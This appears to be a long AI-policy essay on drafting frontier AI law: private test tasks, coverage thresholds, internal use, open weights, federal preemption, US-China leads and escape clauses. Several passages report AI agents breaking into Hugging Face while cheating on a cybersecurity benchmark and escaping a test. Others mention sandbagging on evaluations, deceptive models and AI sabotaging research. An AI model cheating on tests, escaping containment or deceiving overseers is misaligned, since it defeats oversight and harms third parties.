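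Outsiders can still check such a test. Before using the tasks, the regulator can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from their text. When it later retires and publishes the tasks, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody altered them. The regulator can also compare a model's results on public and private tasks of equal difficulty. If the model solves 80 of 100 public tasks but only 60 of 100 private ones, the gap is about three times the standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The model has probably seen the public tasks, or very similar ones, in training.

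Keeping test tasks private helps most when the developer wants a high score, for example on a test of whether safeguards hold. It helps less when a high score would trigger new obligations, because a developer that wants its model to look weak at hacking needs to know only the test's subject. Evaluators would still have to train the model further to find out what it can do.

Test tasks are also hard to keep secret. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can record every task, so an evaluator has to run the test in a separate environment or retire each task once the model has seen it. If the regulator retires tasks, a collection of 1,000 would last ten months at 100 tasks per test and twelve new models a year. The model may also search for the answers. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

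Errors last longer in a secret test because fewer people can find them. Independent experts should therefore review the tasks before use, and a developer that fails should be able to have the appeal body examine any task it disputes. Tasks about weapons, unlike the rest, should stay secret even after the regulator retires them, because an attacker may learn something from a good question about how to make a pathogen.

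## Deciding who and what is covered

Even a well-designed test has no effect on a developer the law exempts. Suppose a law makes the leading company wait 90 days before it uses a new model, while an exempt rival is two months behind. The rival can start using an equally capable model a month before the leader does. Customers, investors and researchers will have reason to move to the rival, and the leader will have reason to campaign against the law. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and a law with gaps strengthens those incentives.

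How much a gap in coverage matters depends on what the law requires. Reporting an incident is a small burden, so hardly any company would move to avoid it, but a compulsory delay can make a company lose its lead. As a rough guide, a law that delays the leader by three months has to cover every developer less than three months behind.

### Models, uses or companies

A law can apply to models with certain properties, to certain uses of AI, or to the companies that develop it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues for regulating the companies. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

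They think that regulating uses would burden far more people than regulating developers. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required an impact assessment for any AI system that materially affected someone's access to a job or a loan. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill would also have done little about a model that had learned during training to deceive people, since its users generally couldn't have detected this.

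Regulating models avoids that problem but requires a definition of a model. Developers constantly adjust and combine models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how large a change makes a model new. A law with a compute threshold also has to specify whether the total includes computing power used to produce artificial training data or spent on failed runs. If two states made different choices, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

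Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might hire a saboteur, or let a foreign government steal a new training method. It might have a very capable model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker one with it. Each might be safe on its own, but the first could use the second.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration. A covered company could have to report regularly on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or uses, so nobody would have to decide which systems count as new models. They compare this with finance, where US law largely regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly and a failure inside the company can make a safe product risky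 overnight. Drugs change slowly, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

One objection is that a company could divide its research among several subsidiaries, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. The split would also be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier. It would be harder to notice a company describing its research as product development. The law would need accounting rules for this, although disputes about salaries and chip bills are still easier to settle than disputes about what a model is.

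The other, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a high spending threshold would exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think the leading companies would still need their own rules, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

A drafter can combine the two approaches. Duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security and incident reporting, should apply to the company. The decision to release a model should depend on what it can do, whoever built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed trigger, which covers all the risky activities of any company that has trained a model above a compute threshold.

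### Revenue tests

California and New York use a mixed trigger of this kind, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a similar Utah bill, HB 286, which combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with the same revenue figure.

Revenue is easy to check, and the test exempts start-ups. But a company usually earns money from a model after building it, so the test can miss a developer when its technology is newest. OpenAI released GPT-4, then probably the most capable model in the world, in March 2023. The company had reportedly earned less than $30 million in 2022. A $500 million test would have exempted it throughout 2023, unless the law had counted Microsoft, its largest investor, as part of the same group.

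Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, could stay exempt for much longer because it planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product. Outsiders don't know how capable its models are, but under a revenue test they could surpass those of every covered company while Safe Superintelligence still had only the lighter duties.

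Research spending is a better measure than revenue because the company spends the money before the model exists. But a spending threshold of $1 billion might also have missed OpenAI in 2022, when it reportedly lost about $540 million. A law could cover any frontier developer that exceeds either $500 million in revenue or a similar amount in research spending. This would include well-funded companies without customers and still exempt small ones.

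### Use inside the company

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why a law that covers models only after public release is too narrow. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, roughly 95% of the agents that escaped from the test were running an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released that month.

Internal use is hard to define because a developer has to run a model to train and test it. An exemption for testing would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began during a cybersecurity test. The exemption should therefore depend on how well the developer has isolated the model, whatever the purpose of the work. A model in a sealed environment could be exempt. The duties would begin once it can reach the internet, use the company's passwords or change the training of another model. If the developer found that the environment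 wasn't fully sealed, it would have to report that as an incident.

The law could also restrict one specific internal use. AI Futures Project, for example, would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Companies would then probably release their models to the public before using them for this research, which would give society more time to respond. It would also take longer for AI systems to become able to sabotage the research or train their successors to share their goals. Auditors would have to decide from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

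Companies will object that a law on internal use interferes with everyday engineering, and they are partly right. If staff needed permission each time they gave a model access to another tool, work would slow down even when the risk was tiny. For most changes, a record that evaluators can inspect would be enough. Companies would need advance approval only when a model first passes a capability limit.

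### Open-weight models

A company that offers a model through its own service can watch for misuse, correct a weakness or withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them, remove the model's refusals and run it on private computers. Duties that apply after release then have little effect, so the duties for open-weight models have to apply before publication.

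Regulating companies by size works worst when they publish model weights. If a small company publishes a dangerous model just once, even a fine that bankrupts it will not bring the weights back. The test before publication should therefore be the same for companies of every size.

There are good reasons not to ban open weights altogether. Researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, hospitals can use it without sending patients' records to another company, and no supplier can cut off a customer's access. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them at that time. Models were much weaker then, so the recommendation is poor evidence about 2026 models, but its approach still makes sense. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation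 duties unless they present systemic risk.

As a compromise, a rule could require a developer to offer a powerful model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights. If users discovered a dangerous ability in that time, the developer could still keep the weights private. The wait would reduce the risk but not remove it, because some abilities appear only after further training.

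No national law can fully solve the problem. If a foreign company publishes a dangerous model, a government can order websites at home to remove it, but copies will remain elsewhere. A law that covers only the leading domestic companies may therefore do little more than delay when similar capabilities become freely available, though the delay still gives people time to repair software and improve defences.

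### State and federal rules

In the United States, the drafter also has to decide whether a federal law should override, or "preempt", state laws. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, argue that regulation of the models themselves belongs at the federal level. The main reason is that a company trains a frontier model once and then serves it everywhere, as the pseudonymous newsletter writer lockestep1776 explains in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*. A state can sensibly regulate the sale of a chatbot to a local teenager, but a state rule on training affects users across the country.

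Differences between states also cost money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

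The industry's usual complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws also exaggerates how many matter here. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which found that states enacted 276 AI-related laws between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Most of the others did things like fund research or set up task forces.

How the laws differ also matters. lockestep1776 says that New York has in effect set the deadline for incident reports in both states, because its deadline is shorter than California's usual one. But a company can satisfy both states by meeting the shorter deadline, which is a tolerable burden. Contradictory rules are worse. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a debate on 1 December, the association's president, Matt Schruers, gave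 the example of online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal information companies would need for them.

Amodei wants a federal law that lets states set stricter rules. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he argues that because the situation is urgent, the law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling on the strength of safety regulation". If Congress sets the requirements too low, a state can raise them without waiting for another federal law. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that independent legislatures also produce ideas that a single regulator would miss.

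Federal proposals have moved towards this position. The White House framework of March 2026 said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, the House draft from June, would have frozen for three years state laws on how companies build AI, but let states regulate its use (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). July's FRONTIER Act would override state laws only where it sets new duties, on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws survive even in these areas. The Senate negotiators' September draft, however, would override state AI laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan,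 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

States would take a risk by giving up their powers for a federal system that does not exist yet. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal, which specifies preemption in much more detail than the thresholds, measurements or institutions that would assess companies. A drafter can protect the states by keeping each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty takes effect and the agency has the staff to enforce it.

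A federal minimum also needs a way to decide whether a state law is stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would decide this under Trahan's revision. A state law with a shorter deadline or a lower threshold is obviously stricter. But suppose federal law requires an audit every six months and a state requires a yearly audit with much deeper access. A company could argue in court for years about which one protects the public better. The law could avoid many of these disputes by treating a state requirement as stricter whenever a company can comply with both. It could also reduce duplication by having companies file one report with a federal agency, which would pass it on to the states.

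Waiting periods and limits on research are better suited to federal law than reporting duties are. A single state can change what companies publish, but it has less power over a company that trains its models elsewhere and doesn't sell them in the state. But if Congress does nothing, state rules with gaps are better than none. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Lau and colleagues think the states may still move faster.

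### Developers in other countries

A national law can apply to foreign companies that want to sell in the country. The EU takes this approach, and it works because few developers want to lose such a large market. But it gives the EU no control over a model that a foreign company uses only in its home country.

For the United States, the main concern is China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They follow it partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can also copy proven methods, steal secrets, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies buy it.

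The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found an average gap of about seven months between the public releases of comparable models. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the true American lead is about two months longer. The headline figures do not appear to include those two months.

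The larger figure fits a calculation by the Institute for Progress. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months, but it had little evidence to calibrate that number. The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies don't use their chips much more efficiently than American companies do. ChinaTalk defends this assumption, arguing that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and that Chinese innovations spread to American companies too.

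AI Futures Project estimates that America currently leads China by 4 to 8 months. It thinks China would take longer, a year, to catch up after an American halt, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distil or algorithms to copy. The group gives no detailed calculation for this judgement. It supports ChinaTalk's estimate but is only partly independent of it, since both depend heavily on how much China gains from American work.

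The compute figures give a rough idea of how much a restriction would cost. If each halving of the ratio takes away the same amount of time, then a ratio of 16, which is four doublings, gives 3.25 months per doubling. Leaving distillation aside, the long-run lead would be:

| American research compute | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 13 months |
| Cut to a half | 8 | about 10 months |
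| Cut to a quarter | 4 | 6.5 months |
| Cut to a sixteenth | 1 | none |

A moderate restriction therefore reduces the lead less than one might expect, and ChinaTalk reaches the same conclusion. But a company that had to cut the share of its chips used for research from 80% to 5% would be in the last row. A restriction that severe could last only a limited time unless China adopted something similar.

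Longer waits before public release may narrow America's lead over China even less. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to distil it, so the gap might hardly change. But such a delay would not limit internal use. New defences against distillation could also weaken the argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, Chinese companies will gain less from public American models, so delaying those models will slow them less.

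These estimates suggest that the United States can regulate its own developers without waiting for China to agree. A single delay of 90 days is much shorter than even the lowest estimate of the lead. Repeated delays add up, though, if each one also postpones the next model. The AI Futures Project thinks national pacing can gain at most about a year of time, while an international agreement could gain years.

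### Why voluntary agreements are fragile

The White House Accord covers only the companies that chose to sign it. The six that signed in September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They include most of the leading American developers, but not Amazon, which trains its own models, or any Chinese company. A new competitor could also stay out, and signatories face no legal penalty for leaving.

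AI Futures Project calls voluntary limits very fragile because one company's withdrawal could lead all the others to resume racing. Suppose each of six companies has a 95% chance of keeping its promise in any given quarter, and a single withdrawal ends the agreement. The agreement then has a 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, chance of lasting a year. The true chance could be higher if companies watch one another and value their reputations, or lower if they all come under pressure at once.

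Antitrust law makes a stronger private agreement difficult. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts judge most cooperation by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. But an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output is illegal even if it has good effects. A promise by competitors to develop AI more slowly could fall into this category.

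Saying that the agreement is for safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies might have a better argument if they shared safety research while each decided its own timetable, but this would do much less to slow anyone down. A law on joint research gives such projects only partial protection.

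Amodei acknowledges the problem in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, which quotes him as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Embedded evaluators avoid most of the difficulty, because each company can admit them without making an agreement with its competitors. Congress could exempt agreements to limit development from antitrust law. The exemption should cover only published limits that a public body has approved, and should exclude prices, wages and customers. Otherwise the companies could use safety meetings to divide the market. But if Congress is going to legislate, it would do better to impose the limits on all companies, because an exemption would let them cooperate but wouldn't stop any of them from leaving the agreement.

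### The case against wide coverage

Compliance costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year, that is a quarter of revenue for a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. Large companies may therefore come to like a demanding law, because it keeps new competitors out.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that websites used when Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% in the first week and were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both effects had faded by the end of the year. A frontier AI law could have a longer-lasting effect if it delayed a start-up until it ran out of money.

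Wide coverage also takes up the time of the government's few AI experts, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather spend on the leading companies.

These are strong reasons to exempt small developers from yearly audits, long safety frameworks and embedded evaluators, but weaker reasons to exempt a dangerous model. If a start-up's model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the start-up should have to protect it as carefully as Google would have to. The regulator could keep the cost down by running a short screening test for free and requiring a full trial only if the result is worrying. A company that grows past the revenue or spending limit could have six months to meet the heavier duties, unless one of its models has already crossed a capability limit.

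## Planning how the rule will change

The spending, revenue and compute thresholds that determine which companies a law covers will go out of date. Developers can plan for this if they know in advance who can change a threshold, on what evidence, and how soon the change takes effect. Many countries raise their income tax thresholds with inflation every year, and taxpayers can still plan because anyone can work out the new figures from published prices.

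### How fast a fixed number ages

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold drop takes ln 10 / ln r years. Researchers disagree widely about r.

| Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold drop | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
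| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

The range from 2 to 6 comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of 3. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

The highest rates, 16 to 60, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI is a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has some interest in a high figure. But the figures also differ because the older estimate of 3 uses data up to 2023 and concentrates on pretraining, while MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. A reader who commented on the paper thought 16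 to 26 was reasonable, if slightly high, for the falling cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for progress in algorithms. The distinction matters for a law because a cheap model that does well on benchmarks may be less dangerous than its score suggests.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on a common scale and finds progress somewhat faster than earlier studies did, though its results are broadly consistent with theirs. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute required to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

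A single rate may not fit models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Both changes help large models more than small ones. A rate estimated from the largest models could therefore be much too high for a low threshold, such as the 10²³ operations in President Biden's order for models trained on biological data.

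A limit in dollars becomes outdated faster than one in FLOP because it is affected by cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a tenfold drop takes about 20 months.

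The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues, the largest run in two years will use about 25 times as much compute as a threshold set just below today's largest run. A drafter therefore has to decide whether the threshold should cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, which means lowering it over time, or only the few most advanced developers, which means raising it.

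### Five ways to revise a rule

| Tool | Who uses it | Notice for developers | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexing | The legislature writes a formula and an agency calculates the result | Years, if the rate is fixed | Errors in the rate build up; companies may influence the data |
| Scheduled review | A public body recommends changes and the legislature decides | Usually many months | The legislature ignores the recommendations |
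| Amendment by an agency | The agency, often subject to a veto | Usually a few months | The agency moves the limit to suit a company |
| Expiry date | The legislature, when it passes the law | Known from the start, but not what will follow | Opponents block renewal, or renewal becomes a formality |
| Escape clause | An official or body that the law names | Little or none | The exception becomes normal |

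With automatic indexing, a law could start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and divide it by 3 each year. Developers could then calculate the threshold for any future year. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of six each year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years and eight times too high after three, so the legislature would still have to check the rate every year or two.

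The choice of index matters as much as the rate. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have raised its $100 million cost threshold in line with consumer prices, even though the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026) show in *Radical Optionality* that the threshold would soon have failed. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The $6 million excludes earlier experiments, but it is far below the threshold.

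Once the law sets a fixed rate, nobody can adjust it to favour one company. If the agency instead re-estimates the rate each year, the threshold will follow the technology better, but the agency regains some discretion because it chooses the data. Developers may also keep their most efficient methods secret to keep the estimate low.

California chose scheduled review for SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before it trains a model that the law will apply. Only the legislature can change the definitions, so companies will have plenty of notice. The greater danger is that the legislature will fail to update the 10²⁶ threshold as it goes out of date.

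The EU lets an agency, the European Commission, make the change. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three, so developers will normally have at least three months' notice. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

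Three months may still be too short for a company that has already started training. It could begin a run below the threshold and find that an amendment has brought the model under the law by the time training ends. Each amendment should therefore say whether the threshold that applies is the one in force when training starts or when it ends, and give developers of existing models a date by which to comply.

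Winter and Bullock prefer to leave definitions to an agency because it can update them faster than a legislature. They concede that agencies answer less directly to voters and that giving them too much power can raise constitutional problems in the United States. They would therefore keep the power narrow and have elected politicians oversee it. Narrow limits also make favouritism harder. Without them, an agency might raise the threshold just enough to exempt a favoured company's model. A statute could let the agency cut the threshold by up to 90% in a year but at most double it, and require it to publish its evidence for either change.

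Expiry dates force the legislature to reconsider a law, but they also help people who want no rule at all, because blocking a vote is usually easier than winning one. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, had supporters in both parties but still lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it six weeks later. Temporary powers can also outlast their original expiry date. In 2001 Congress put a limit of about four years on many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, then made most of them permanent and kept extending others until 2020.

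A temporary burden such as a pause should have an expiry date, but the basic duties to report incidents and protect model weights should not, since the need for them is unlikely to disappear on a particular day. If a threshold is set to expire, the law should specify its replacement, because otherwise a deadlocked legislature could leave the law without one.

### What the European delay did to companies

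The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems show that changing a law late causes problems. The rules do not cover the development of frontier models, but a moving deadline would cause frontier developers the same problems.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them once it decided that adequate standards and other compliance support were available. Companies would then have had 6 months to comply, or 12 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley (2025) pointed out that there was no clear test for what was adequate. The proposal also set final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, in case the standards were late (PwC, *EU’s Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain*).

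Parliament and the Council turned these final dates into fixed ones in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Companies no longer have to guess when the Commission will decide, and Legal 500 advises them not to count on another extension.

But the fixed dates came very late. According to the law firm Garrigues, the EU published the Omnibus on 24 July and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. PwC had warned of legal uncertainty if the change did not pass in time. For eight months, a careful company had to prepare for August 2026 knowing the work might not be needed until much later. *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that the proposal was already slowing companies' investment in compliance and unsettling people who work in AI governance.

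Companies could not safely rely on the proposal either. It would have given providers of existing generative AI systems until 2 February 2027 to mark their output as artificial, but the final law set the deadline two months earlier, on 2 December 2026.

Postponing one deadline can weaken the next. Suppose early preparation costs a company €1 million, plus €0.6 million to redo some work if the deadline moves and the standards turn out differently. A company that waits pays €1.5 million for a last-minute rush if the deadline holds, but only €1 million if it moves. Waiting is cheaper if the company thinks the chance of a postponement is above about 45%, and after one postponement, more companies may put the chance that high.

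There was still a good case for the delay. The European Union attributed it to late standards and late national authorities, and companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* argued that, once the standards and guidance are in place, firms need six months to review the standards, test their systems and make changes. Industry welcomed the new dates, according to ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*, although the people it quotes work for companies that sell security and data products. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this.

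The delay also widened an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this to each type and model, so a company that sells one unit before that date can keep selling identical units afterwards. The sixteen-month delay therefore gave companies that much longer to release exempt systems. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, says this encourages companies to release the riskiest systems early, because those have the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, adds that a hiring system released before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely.

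The EU could have avoided this by postponing the duties without postponing the cut-off for the exemption. Systems released after 2 August 2026 would then have had to comply from December 2027, and companies would have gained nothing by rushing.

The legislature could also have kept the link to standards but used a trigger that anyone can observe. For example, the duties could start six months after the standards appear in the EU's Official Journal, or on a fixed final date if that comes first. The final date is necessary because companies help write the standards and could otherwise delay the law by delaying that work. The legislature should also adopt any postponement at least six months before the old deadline, when fewer companies have paid for compliance.

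### Two arguments for holding back

Winter and Bullock would avoid most of these revisions by not writing detailed rules yet. Their "radical optionality" means building the government's ability to regulate before deciding what to regulate. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and this could happen within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
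- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

A government that accepts these assumptions would start collecting confidential reports from developers now, so that its staff learn to handle them before an emergency. It would also require public transparency and independent audits, and protect whistleblowers. It would expand its own testing of models, help companies secure their weights, and hire far more experts, perhaps including a reserve of people from industry it could call on in a crisis. Winter and Bullock think these measures would hardly slow innovation. They would put almost no limit on spending for them, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost.

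This argument works for money but less well for experts and political attention, because a government cannot simply buy more of them. If the few people who understand frontier models spend their time on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing, better measures may go without staff. Winter and Bullock also discuss the objection that a government with more capacity will find more reasons to use it. They reply that reports and tests are much harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down, and that elected politicians should oversee the agencies.

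In *A Moving Target*, Leicht doubts that anyone knows enough to write a comprehensive law. He wrote it in July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws. His main example is the AI Act. Lawmakers first aimed it at AI systems in use, then added compute thresholds when general-purpose models became important. Developers then began to get more capability from inference, and the law again fitted less well because its thresholds were for pretraining.

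He considers whether lawmakers could see such changes coming. They can learn little from the number of chips a company buys, because the same chips can serve many kinds of AI. A research breakthrough may not become public until it is already in a product. Lawmakers could wait for effects on jobs or the economy, but a sudden jump in capability might cause harm before those statistics are published.

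He is not satisfied with contingent rules either. If an expert panel decides whether the condition has been met, companies cannot predict its decision. If the condition depends on a specific test, they can train for the test or make the model deliberately fail it. He adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing until later.

His doubts about measurement have gained support from later evidence, including Anthropic's disclosure of how little compute its 2026 models needed and METR's widely differing time horizons for a single model. His political objection has weakened. Since the attack on Hugging Face, a law triggered by a model's ability to break into computer systems might apply from its first day, so politicians could show voters an immediate result.

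Leicht supports transparency rules and better state capacity, and he opposes a moratorium because the government might suddenly have to act. That possibility is also the main difficulty with waiting to write detailed rules, because officials will have to improvise their decisions if a serious incident happens first. The order against Claude Fable 5 came less than eight weeks after Winter and Bullock published their essay. Officials with more expertise might have assessed the jailbreak better, but expertise alone would not have given Anthropic written reasons, a workable deadline or a right of appeal.

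Winter and Bullock recognise part of this danger. They expect an unprepared government to regulate more harshly and less competently, and they chose not to recommend broader emergency powers because they thought the US government was already misusing the ones it had. But leaving those powers as they are does not restrain an official who wants to use them. To do that, the legislature would have to limit them before an emergency.

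Uncertainty about the technology is a better reason to delay setting numerical thresholds than to delay setting procedures. We may not know what score on a hacking test should trigger stronger security in 2028, but a legislature can already decide who may issue an emergency order, what evidence they need and when the order ends. These decisions depend little on how developers train their models. They also fit an approach that starts with principles and adds more specific rules later.

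### What an escape clause should contain

The same applies to relaxing a rule. If the law provides no way to do it, officials may simply stop enforcing the rule in an emergency. But an escape clause can easily stay active too long. In March 2020 the EU activated the general escape clause in its limits on government borrowing, so that countries could spend more during the pandemic. The activation had no fixed end date and lasted until the end of 2023. The reformed rules of 2024 limit each activation to a year, though the Council can extend it. The Council consists of the governments that want to borrow, so they still help decide on their own exception.

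For frontier AI, suppose attackers are using a flaw in the software that runs hospitals, and only an unreleased model can find a repair quickly. A clause for this case might read:

> If the national cybersecurity agency certifies that attackers are exploiting a flaw in critical infrastructure, and that no released model can help repair it in time, the regulator may let developers give named defenders access to a model that has not completed its safety tests. The permission covers every developer with a suitable model and ends after 14 days, unless the appeal body agrees to extend it. Developers must still secure the weights, monitor use and report incidents. The regulator announces the permission within 24 hours and publishes its reasons within 30 days.

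The clause describes a specific event, because a condition such as "national interest" would fit almost any case. The cybersecurity agency certifies the emergency, and it gains nothing from letting a developer skip tests. Under OpenAI's adjustment clause, the company that benefits also judges whether the condition is met.

The clause relaxes only the duty that stands in the way of the repair. Companies must still report incidents, because an untested model is more likely to cause one than a tested model, though they would probably like reporting suspended too while their engineers are busy. After 14 days the ordinary rule returns without a vote. The defenders then lose access unless the model has passed its tests, so the developer should continue testing during the emergency.

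A clause can also be so broad that it removes the reason to comply. In the earlier example of the unsafe model, a 19% chance of a block was enough to make the developer build safeguards. It would therefore skip them if it expected the clause to excuse it more than about 81% of the time, or more than about 57% of the time if it could still use a blocked model internally.

Drafters should also limit how often officials can use the clause. If officials need it three times in a year, the events are no longer exceptional and the ordinary rule probably no longer suits the technology. The clause could require the regulator to propose a permanent amendment within 60 days of the third use, so that developers know what will apply next time.

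## Testing a draft: a waiting period for AI that builds AI

The emergency clause above relaxes a rule for a rare event. Most of a drafter's work goes into rules that apply to every new generation of models. Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 contains a proposal for one that is specific enough to turn into legal text and test. The essay sets out five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier, which the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI summarises:

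- Risk assessment. Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they start to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
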